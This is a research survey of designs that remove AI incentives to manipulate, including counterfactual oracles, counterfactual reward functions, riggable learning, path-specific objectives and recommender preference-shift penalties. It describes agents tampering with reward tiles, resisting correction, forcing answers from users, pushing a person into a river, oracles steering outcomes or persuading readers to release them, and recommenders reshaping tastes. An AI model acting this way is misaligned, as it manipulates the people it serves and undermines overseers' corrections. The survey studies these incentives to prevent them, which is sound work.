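Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. In an erasure, when nobody read the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount between 0 and 25. When people read the forecast, the company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting what companies would earn if nobody read its forecasts. The experiment confirms what the oracle learns to predict, but the network was far too simple to test the design against a system capable of manipulation.

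Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world, because its answer assumes that nobody reads it. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. The chance is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, but announcing 0.4 would lower it to about 0.31, so the counterfactual answer is wrong as soon as she reads it. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make the chance equal the number announced. An oracle that has to give an answer that stays correct after publication can therefore choose among these three, and a capable system could learn to use that choice to steer her company.

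Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities containing exactly those that could result if a reader settled on any part of the set and acted on it. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which always exists, so it has no choice about what to report. For the startup, this set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because reactions that start from 0.4 drift downwards. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling value runs from 0.10 to 0.90, which is too wide to be of much use to the founder. The oracle still influences the outcome in both versions, which Heitzig accepts because people consult an oracle to act on what they learn.

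LawZero, a research organisation, takes another approach to counterfactual questions in training a predictor called Scientist AI. The developers ask how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer, then repeat the question for different answers. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *The Scientist AI* and call accurate evaluation of these counterfactuals an open problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training must never use the consequences of published predictions. If several answers would still be accurate once published, separate code picks one by written criteria that people can audit. The trained system therefore doesn't make the choice, but someone still has to decide which self-fulfilling prophecy is best.

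### The cost of hiding answers

Every erasure discards an answer that somebody wanted. Keeping erasures rare limits the loss but slows learning. If developers hide one answer in a hundred, it takes 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Learning about rare events is even slower. If one bank in 500 fails, the oracle gets about one scored failure for every 50,000 questions.

In the forum discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant said that a long run of zero rewards for published answers might teach the oracle the wrong thing. Another replied that developers could skip the training update for those answers. They could also train the oracle on other data first and use the scored answers only to keep it up to date.

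The predicted event also has to happen when the answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is erased. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best suggestions for using a counterfactual oracle involved speeding up difficult human work by predicting what people would produce. In an erasure, those people have to do the work themselves.

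For some questions, erasing the answer is unacceptable. If an oracle predicts that a dam will burst, hiding the answer to score it leaves people without a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model, so people can read every real answer. The paper also notes that people want warnings to be self-negating. A forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it suits that purpose, even though a successful warning keeps the forecast from coming true. But without real erasures, developers can't directly check whether the model correctly predicts what happens when nobody is warned.

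### Leaks between hidden and published answers

The design fails if information about a hidden answer reaches people some other way. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn developers not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might predict this, and its best answer would then account for the effect of people reading the second oracle's answer.

That rule may be hard to follow. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want an answer to every question, and so to rephrase the question and ask again after an erasure. The paper also describes two companies whose oracles forecast the same prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer, but accounts for people seeing the other's.

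The bank example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two firms each run an oracle and independently hide one answer in a hundred, and a published failure forecast near 100 percent from either firm starts a run. If the second oracle forecasts failure, depositors see that forecast in 99 percent of the rounds when the first oracle's answer is hidden, and the bank fails. In the other 1 percent, both answers are hidden and the bank fails a tenth of the time. The first oracle's most accurate answer is therefore 99.1 percent, and the same reasoning applies to the second. Each oracle's forecast makes the other's accurate, though neither is rewarded for its own influence. Two forecasts of 10 percent would be just as stable, but the scoring doesn't make that pair more likely. Hiding both answers in the same rounds would remove the problem here, but the firms would have to coordinate.

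Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding these interactions altogether requires the oracle to predict a world in which oracles can't exist. They know of no way to train for that, and for some questions such a world would be too different from the real one for the prediction to be useful.

### Answers that harm without earning a reward

An answer can do harm even if the oracle never gains from it. With more nervous depositors, an honest forecast of 10 percent could start a run on the bank. In the forum discussion, one participant worried that early in training the oracle might happen to produce a message that persuades its readers to release it. The reply was that training does not push the oracle toward such messages, and that the chance of producing one at random is infinitesimal. This is a good answer for an elaborate piece of persuasion, but a weaker one for the bank, because a single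 plausible number can do the damage there.

Developers can add a separate check on what people get to read. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its developers believe to be safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using a second copy of the predictor to assess whether revealing an answer would cause harm, without changing the answer. Bengio and colleagues likewise withhold an answer when the predicted harm exceeds a threshold, though their safety argument doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A predictor that underestimates a danger for those reasons may also let through the answer that creates it.

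The claim that training puts no pressure towards manipulation assumes that the oracle can't alter its grader. Another participant asked what would stop a very capable oracle from doing so, given that people have agreed not to look at the answer during an erasure. One proposed defence is a grader so simple that there is little to attack. It measures the distance between the stored answer and an outcome that developers collected independently.

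The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could use a published answer, which gets no reward itself, to make later questions easier. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this a condition of their design. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that ordinary training produces such an oracle, but they don't know how to make that outcome more likely.

### Counterfactual reward functions

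When people can correct an agent's objective while it is running, the agent can gain by influencing the corrections. In their 2019 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. Its reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first, but the user corrects it if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the value of rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes whatever reward it will receive sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

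One remedy is current-reward-function optimization. At each time $k$, the agent judges all the future states it might reach by the reward function it has now. Writing $S_t$ for the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_k$ for the current reward function's parameters, it maximizes

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Changing the reward function no longer makes a future state look better. But the agent may foresee that a corrected reward function would change its later actions, which gives it a reason to protect the current function. It then avoids the user and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its current function will determine all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

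The counterfactual remedy starts from a fixed safe policy, which serves as the baseline. The agent estimates what its reward function would have become if it had followed that policy, and uses the result to judge the states it actually reaches:

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t).$$

Here $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the parameters under the safe policy. Suppose this policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that it would have ended up with a reward for diamonds, so it pursues diamonds. Switching the tiles would not help it, because the switch would not have happened under the safe policy. In the television shop, the assistant might aim to satisfy the wants customers would have expressed after browsing a plain catalogue. Teaching them to like the shop's stock would then not increase its reward.

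The counterfactual agent can prepare for corrections before they arrive, whereas the agent that looks only at its current reward function may push rocks into the goal area only to clear them out later. But the counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. It can also still benefit from learning more about what the user would have wanted, and Everitt and colleagues warn that this could extend to interrogating the user by force. They suggest combining the two remedies, so that the agent plans for corrections but has no reason to resist a change to the correction process. If the counterfactual method caused trouble, the user could then switch the agent to using its current reward function.

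Both remedies assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can inspect the reward function, the agent may have a reason to change it, for instance to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an agent can steer the process that teaches it its goal. In their main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. A child whose goal is to be a banker gets 10 points for becoming one, while a child whose goal is to be a doctor gets only 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, so the learning process is riggable. Even if asking the mother loses the child 1 point under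 either goal, the child asks her, because 9 is more than 1. It could have kept that point by asking the father, whichever goal was right.

To define the terms, let $h$ be a complete history of actions and observations, and let $\mu$ be an environment the agent might be in. A learning process $\rho$ gives the probability of each reward function $R$ after each history. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ links reward functions to environments so that

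$$P(R \mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The environment determines the right goal, and the agent's history only provides evidence about which environment it is in. For example, if a child's parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact the child can't change.

Unriggable is a weaker condition. Let $e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R \mid h,\rho)R$ be the average reward function after history $h$. A process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$, the expected value

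$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m,\pi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The agent can't push the learning towards one goal on average. Every uninfluenceable process meets this condition, but some processes meet it and still allow manipulation. Imagine that a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess and gives it the goal of that side winning. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals without swapping the sides. Either goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

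Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same average reward functions and so the same optimal behaviour. In the chess example, the optimal behaviour is still to lose, so a process can satisfy the stricter definition yet teach a goal that nobody intended.

Their general fix is to define the goal as whatever the learning process would have produced under a fixed default policy. They tested it in a grid world where the agent starts next to some money, a stethoscope and the father, with the mother two steps away. The money is worth 10 under the banker goal, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor goal, and each step costs 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the correct goal is whatever she would say. The table gives the reward under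 that goal.

| What the agent knows about the parents | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks mother, then takes money: 9.5 | Goes straight to money: 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody, takes money: −0.1 | Goes straight to stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each may say either, independently | Asks father: 2.45 | Asks mother: 5.0 |
| Both will give the same answer, but it is unknown which | Asks father: 5.2 | Asks father: 5.2 |

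In the second case, the ordinary learner has an incentive not to ask. Until it asks, it treats each goal as equally likely and expects 4.9 from taking the money. Asking would leave it with the doctor goal, which is worth much less. The counterfactual learner does at least as well in every row, but the researchers had already defined the mother's answer as correct. The results therefore show how much a manipulable learning process can reduce performance, but not how to choose a good default policy.

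Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking one.

### Estimating a world without the system

An erasure gives developers real data about what happens when nobody reads an answer. A counterfactual reward function usually has to rely on an estimate of what would have happened under the safe policy, because the agent did not follow it. Everitt and colleagues say the agent can learn to make this estimate if the process that produces people's feedback is stable and works the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. The shop could help by giving some customers only the catalogue and recording what they want. But if assistants have been shaping tastes for years, they will already have influenced what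 those customers want.

The further the imagined world is from the real one, the less evidence the data can provide about it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that if a hypothetical contradicts the training data, any probability could appear valid. Rubi and Johannes add that, with no outside check on the counterfactual, training may favour an imagined world that is easy to predict over an accurate one.

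Even a perfect estimate would exclude some influence that people welcome. A customer may learn from the assistant that a cheaper screen suits their room better, and so come to want it. A reward function based on the catalogue alone would still favor the screen they would have wanted without the advice.

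## Path-specific objectives: ignoring gains that pass through the person

Counterfactual reward functions protect an agent's goal from the agent's own influence. But an agent can also pursue an acceptable goal in an unacceptable way, as when a recommender gets more clicks by making its users' tastes easier to predict. Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022, leave the reward unchanged but calculate each action's value by counting all gains except those that come through the user's preferences.

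### Delicate state

The method divides the world into delicate state, which is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for, and robust state, which is everything else. A user's preferences are the main example of delicate state, because deliberate pressure can shift them and nobody can write down which preferences a user ought to have.

Farquhar and colleagues list several reasons a reward may be hard to specify. Ranking people's political views may be unethical, and even where a ranking exists, designers may not trust themselves to describe it. The reward may be unenforceable if the delicate part is the program that computes it, because an agent that rewrites the program also removes the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid some rewards, such as one for moving the market price of an asset. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without regard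 to its political consequences.

Path-specific objectives aim to remove the agent's incentive to steer the delicate state in any direction, even towards "good" preferences. The agent should also have no incentive to keep preferences as they are, so users remain free to change their minds.

### How the objective works

To score an action $a$, the developers first choose a default action $\bar a$ and work out how the delicate state $Z$ would evolve after it. They then work out what would follow from $a$ if the delicate state evolved in that default way instead of responding to $a$. The score is the total reward in this hybrid world:

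$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state under the default. In the causal diagram, this deletes the arrows into the delicate state from the action and from the robust state that the action affects. No path then runs from the action through the delicate state to the score, so the agent has no control incentive over the delicate state.

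A reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a forum post by Armstrong and Gorman (2021), gives a simple example. A website suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and the visitor leaves the first time they don't click. The visitor has a 50 percent chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40 percent chance of clicking on a first panda post, but reading it makes them so keen on pandas that they click on every later panda post. Suggesting cat posts therefore gets 0.97 clicks on average, and suggesting panda posts gets 2. If the visitor's interests didn't change, the panda posts would get only 0.66. A path-specific agent uses the 0.66 figure, so it suggests cat posts and gives up about half of the clicks it could have had.

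### Choosing the default

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the delicate state. The table applies them to the assistant in the television shop, with the customer's tastes as the delicate state.

| Default | What the calculation assumes | In the television shop |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | The delicate state evolves as it would under a trusted policy | Tastes develop as if the customer were browsing a plain catalogue |
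| State baseline | The delicate state follows a rule for how it usually changes | Tastes drift at their usual rate |
| Fixed state | The delicate state keeps its current value | Tastes stay as they were when the chat began |

The policy baseline is the most principled, but it requires a simulation good enough to predict what would have happened under the trusted policy. A state baseline needs only some knowledge of how the delicate state tends to change. A fixed state is the simplest and suits cases where little change is likely. The chosen default must not depend on the action being scored, or the incentive to influence the delicate state returns. It also shouldn't depend on the policy in training, because the standard proofs that training converges would no longer apply.

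Several earlier designs fit this scheme. Counterfactual reward functions treat the reward function as the delicate state and use a policy baseline. Current-reward-function optimization uses a fixed state. Decoupled approval uses the policy in training as its baseline. The path-specific version is more general than counterfactual rewards because it lets the delicate state directly affect the rest of the world, as when a customer's tastes affect what they buy.

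An older proposal shows why a default based on the agent's own behaviour can be awkward. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalizes an idea of Chris Olah's in which the agent does whatever would be best if a chosen variable kept the distribution it has under the agent's own policy. In one example, the agent can make ten paperclips, which leads people to press its shutdown button, or shut itself down, in which case nobody presses it. The agent scores 10 for making the paperclips if nobody presses the button, and 10 for shutting down if somebody does.

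Under this rule, an agent that always makes paperclips should shut down instead, because the rule takes the pressed button as given, while an agent that always shuts down should make paperclips. The only consistent policy is to do each half the time. This removes the incentive to destroy the button, even though destroying it would let the agent make nine paperclips undisturbed, but few designers would want an agent that chooses at random. Fixing a default in advance avoids the circularity.

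### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts first. The short path is quick enough, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
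| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. The path-specific agent uses a fixed state, so its calculation keeps the person on the path whatever the agent does. In that calculation, barging earns nothing and leaves the short path blocked, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1.

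If the person falls in by accident, the agent's next calculation fixes the person's state as "in the river". The short path then scores 10, so the agent takes it. The researchers tested this with an agent that had a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step. It occasionally barged the person by mistake and then took the short path on purpose, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They also scored each agent with a penalty of 11 for barging. The ordinary agent got −1, while the path-specific agent got 1 without random errors and 0.9 with them. In a case this simple, designers could have put the penalty in the reward from the start, but the method is meant for cases where they can't write such a penalty.

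Farquhar and colleagues think this responsiveness is often what people want. But it means the agent treats the results of its own mistakes like any other fact. If the shop's assistant accidentally left a customer wanting a much larger screen, its next message would cater to that wish.

### Hidden incentives and context swapping

Developers can also try to avoid rewarding influence by training each decision only on its immediate result. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this protection can fail without any change to the reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it receives. For instance, a recommender can become more accurate by driving away users whose behavior it predicts poorly. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist.

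One test has an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point on the next step, so always defecting averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Cooperating here represents giving up immediate reward to change the situation the agent will meet next, so it is the undesired behavior, although it would normally be the good outcome. An agent that learns only from immediate reward should defect, and agents given ordinary training almost always did.

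The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the learners often learned to cooperate. Each learner still updated only on its immediate reward, but the replacement step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

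This happened even when replacement followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperation coincides with higher rewards. The same correlation can mislead Q-learning without replacement. From a starting point chosen to make the problem possible, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents ended up cooperating most of the time. The cause resembles the confounding that made decoupled Q-learning favour tampering.

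The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its situation, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In tests, this lowered cooperation nearly to the level seen with ordinary training, although with ten learners and replacement at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

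Farquhar and colleagues interpret context swapping as a restricted policy baseline in which the other copies serve as the counterfactual worlds. Learners eventually return to a copy they have already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies also become less alike over time, so they are poor evidence of what would have happened from the learner's present situation.

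### The recommender simulation

Both groups of researchers used the same simulated news service, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the service draws users at random, with more loyal types more likely to be drawn, and the recommender picks an article type for each user. Users click according to their interests. Good recommendations make a user type more loyal, and seeing a topic always makes users more interested in it.

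Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive. Context swapping didn't help. Once the copies had diverged, a good recommendation in one could be bad in another.

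Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate state and loyalty as robust state, because they held that a recommender may fairly win loyalty through good service. They changed only the score that decides which recommenders to copy, recalculating it as if interests had stayed at their starting values, had developed under a recommender that chose at random, or had followed a rule that slightly strengthened each user's favourite topic at every step.

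All three versions reduced the change in users' interests by the end of training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy was about the same as without them, loyalty shifted just as much, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Context swapping looked effective early on because it slowed learning, but it later improved accuracy, and interests ended up changing more.

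Users' interests still drifted under every method. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more, since it repeatedly shows each user the same topics. The path-specific objective removed the reward for changing interests, but good recommendations changed them anyway. The researchers couldn't measure how much of the remaining drift was harmful, because they had no account of how preferences ought to develop.

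### Stability

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable against such undirected pushes. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet.

A single bad case can show that a state is unstable, but no similar test can prove that it is stable. A manipulable state can't be stable under every possible behaviour, since some behaviour would manipulate it by chance. The researchers expect stability to be a reasonable assumption for parts that developers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and perhaps for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many directions. They also note that it could fail if the articles that most interest a user, given their present views,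 also happen to radicalise them. A recommender would then choose those articles even without any incentive to radicalise the user.

Carey (2024) formally defines this kind of influence in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy can move that variable more than a set distance from its value under a baseline policy. This incentive can exist whenever the variable and the score are both downstream of the decision, even if no path connects one to the other. Path-specific objectives cut the connecting path, so they leave impact incentives in place. Developers who want to keep a variable near a particular value need to penalize impact instead, which gives the agent a reason to control the variable.

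Carey adds that whether an incentive appears can depend on how one draws the diagram. A Q-learning system, taken as a whole, can benefit from shaping its future situation. But if one treats only the part that picks the action with the highest current estimate as the agent, changes to the future are a side effect and the control incentive disappears, even though the physical system is the same.

### What experiments cannot measure

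Outside a simulation, developers have to estimate the reward an action would receive if it did not affect the delicate state. They can do this with experiments when only one time step matters, but generally not over several steps, however much data they collect.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when this problem arises. Experiments can't determine a path-specific effect if the action influences a variable that affects the outcome both along a path the calculation keeps and along one it blocks. In the paper's example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which they treat with painkillers. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without it. Experiments can't answer this, because pneumonia affects survival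 both directly and through antibiotics. They can answer the same question about painkillers, because in the paper's model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

Suppose half of all patients get pneumonia, with or without AZT. If the same patients get it in both cases, everyone with pneumonia in the researcher's imagined scenario has antibiotics. If AZT instead protects the patients who would have fallen ill and causes pneumonia in all the others, nobody with pneumonia has antibiotics. Survival could differ greatly between these two possibilities. But each patient in a trial either takes AZT or doesn't, and half of each group would get pneumonia under either possibility.

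A recommender raises the same problem. Its first choices affect what a user has read, which influences later clicks both directly and by changing the user's interests. To separate these two effects, developers need an assumption about how the real and imagined worlds relate. Farquhar and colleagues suggest counterfactual independence, which means roughly that what happens after one action gives no information about how chance events would have turned out after another. Under this assumption, half of the patients with pneumonia in the AZT case would have antibiotics. The designer of a simulation can build in this independence, but nobody can check it with real people because nobody can observe both worlds.

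The researchers accept that their estimates will sometimes be wrong, but argue that even an inaccurate default removes the control incentive as long as the default doesn't depend on the agent's action. This protects against an agent that plans with the edited diagram, but offers less protection if the agent has to learn the rest of the diagram from data.

### When another variable gives the same information

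Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game whose system learns to match a new player against a stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the loss on the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive to arrange such matches, the designers have the system predict purchases as if the player still held their original opinion that the expensive weapon is no better than a cheap longsword.

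This works if the expensive weapon is also a sword. The player learns about fighting with swords from either opponent, and a player whose opinions haven't changed would buy the cheap sword, so the system gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

If the expensive weapon is a mace, the match leads the player to overrate maces and to start learning how to fight with one. These changes always occur together in the system's records, so two explanations fit the data equally well. Players may buy the mace because they overrate it or because they have learned to use it. If the system learns the second explanation, resetting the player's opinion doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps pushing the mace. With enough data, it might find players who learned to use the mace without overrating it, but they would be unusual. One might be an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the system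 would then base its treatment of everyone on that artist.

One of the criticised paper's authors agreed that such side effects remain possible. A commenter then replied that the danger is greater, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

Designers could treat the player's knowledge of the game as delicate too. The reader who gave the panda example noted that each variable added in this way makes the system less able to pursue its goal effectively. With enough such variables, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

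In the television shop, developers also have to choose what to treat as delicate. If only the customer's preferences are delicate, the assistant can still gain from falsely saying that a set has 8K resolution, because that claim works through the customer's beliefs. If beliefs are delicate too, the assistant also gains nothing from a true answer, since the calculation assumes that the customer learned nothing from it. In two simple games, Sahbane (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, uses a formal definition of deception and removes only the paths that give an agent a reason to deceive. To do this in the shop, developers would first have to separate those paths from the ones that carry honest advice, although both run through the customer's beliefs.

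## Penalties on estimated preference shifts

Path-specific objectives remove a recommender's reward for changing its users' interests, but in the simulated news service those interests drifted anyway. To limit the drift itself, a designer can predict how a recommender would change its users and penalize it for the change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model of how users' preferences change, choose reference preferences, and train the recommender on a score that falls as users' preferences move away from the reference preferences.

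### Learning how preferences move

A recommender service can't observe what its users want. It records the lists of items it showed each user, called slates, and the items the user chose. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network that takes a user's history of slates and choices and outputs a probability for each set of preferences the user might have next.

Nobody can check those probabilities directly, so the researchers connect them to something the records do contain. They assume a choice model, a formula for how likely a person with given preferences is to pick each item on a slate. In theirs, the probability rises exponentially with the item's value to the person. If $h$ is the history, $s$ the next slate, $x$ an item and $u$ a possible set of preferences, the predicted chance of choosing $x$ is

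$$P(x \mid s,h)=\sum_u P(x \mid s,u)\,P(u \mid h).$$

The researchers supply the first factor on the right, and the network learns the second. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

The trained model can then forecast the effect of a recommender that nobody has deployed. The recommender produces a slate, the model samples a simulated user's choice from it, and both go into the history before the next round. Averaging many such runs gives an estimate of where users' preferences would end up.

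The penalty also needs a counterfactual estimate of what the user would want now if they had used a different recommender from the start. One network estimates the user's initial preferences from their choices, and another uses that estimate to predict how those preferences would have changed under the other recommender. This loses some information, because initial preferences are only part of the mental state that determines how a person's preferences will change.

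### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues pick a few patterns of preference change that they are fairly willing to trust, call them safe shifts, and treat any large departure from them as a possible problem. They don't try to say which changes are good.

In the first pattern, users keep their initial preferences. The researchers call this very crude, since people change their minds all the time. The second pattern is what they call natural preference shifts, which would ideally be the changes a person would go through with direct access to all the content and the ability to take it in. No such person exists, so the researchers substitute a user who gets random slates, which at least removes the recommender's control over what the user sees.

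They measure departures in units of engagement. Preferences and items are both vectors, and an item's value to a user is $u^\top x$, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Write $x_t$ for the item the user chooses at time $t$ under the recommender's policy $\pi$, and $u_t^\pi$ for the preferences the user has by then. The distance from a safe shift is

$$D(u^\pi,u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t^\pi - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

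The distance is large when users value their chosen items much more than they would have under the safe preferences. It doesn't count changes that don't affect the value of those items. For example, a user who had come to hate opera would add nothing to the distance as long as they never chose an opera.

### The objective

The recommender's score is engagement minus the two distances, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. Substituting the definition of $D$ and collecting terms gives

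$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,x_t^\top u_t^\pi+\nu_1\,x_t^\top u_0+\nu_2\,x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big],$$

where $u_0$ is the user's initial preferences and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ the preferences they would have under random slates. The experiments give the three terms equal weight, which corresponds to setting both $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ to one third. Multiplying by three doesn't change which policy is best, so the recommender in effect maximizes

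$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t^\pi+x_t^\top u_0+x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big].$$

(The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds the distance instead of subtracting it, which would reward shifts. The derivation beside it has the right sign.)

Suppose a video service offers cooking clips, with vector $(1,0)$, and gossip clips, with vector $(0,1)$. A user starts with preferences $(0.8,\,0.2)$ and would reach $(0.7,\,0.4)$ under random slates. One feed shows mostly cooking and leaves the user at $(0.9,\,0.2)$. Another keeps showing gossip until the user reaches $(0.3,\,1.2)$. The table gives the value of one clip at the end.

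| Feed and chosen clip | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Gossip | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

A recommender trained on engagement alone prefers the gossip feed, and one trained on the sum prefers cooking.

Even with the penalty, the recommender has an incentive to influence its users' preferences. Users choose according to what they currently want, so the recommender can raise the second term by keeping their preferences close to where they started. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained only to minimize the distance from initial preferences would act to keep those preferences from changing, which the researchers don't want. They combine the terms to hedge between imperfect definitions of value.

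### Users built to be worth manipulating

To test the method, the researchers needed to know users' real preferences, so they simulated the users. Preferences and items are directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user whose preference points the same way and −1 to one whose preference points the opposite way. Users' preferences start near 130 degrees. At each step, users tend to adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to resemble the one they have just seen. This model of preference change adapts an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

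Carroll and colleagues also made users' choices less random when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, most of all at 270. Predictable users generate more engagement, so a recommender gains by moving people towards those preferences. With random slates, most users drift towards 80 degrees, while a recommender trained for long-term engagement drives them to 270. An item at 270 degrees is worth −0.77 to someone whose preference is still at 130. The researchers chose this set-up so that a system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they note that real settings may not share that property.

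The researchers trained the model only on the slates and choices from 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, and checked it on another 2,500. In half of the 10,000 histories, the recommender showed an even spread of content 80 percent of the time, which is very close to the random feed that defines natural shifts. The data therefore included a lot of evidence about the baseline the model had to estimate, much more than a service would have if it had never shown anyone a random feed.

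### What the penalty changed

The first experiments exclude estimation error because the researchers trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users and computed the metrics from the users' true dynamics. The long-horizon recommenders also count scores from later steps, which the myopic ones ignore. The figures are totals per user, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
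|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead raised engagement but made every other measure worse. Users were choosing items that had negative value under their natural preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

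With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, and users' preferences stayed much closer to the two reference patterns. The higher sum is weak evidence on its own that users were better off, because the recommender was trained to maximize it. The simulation also has no independent measure of value to check the sum against.

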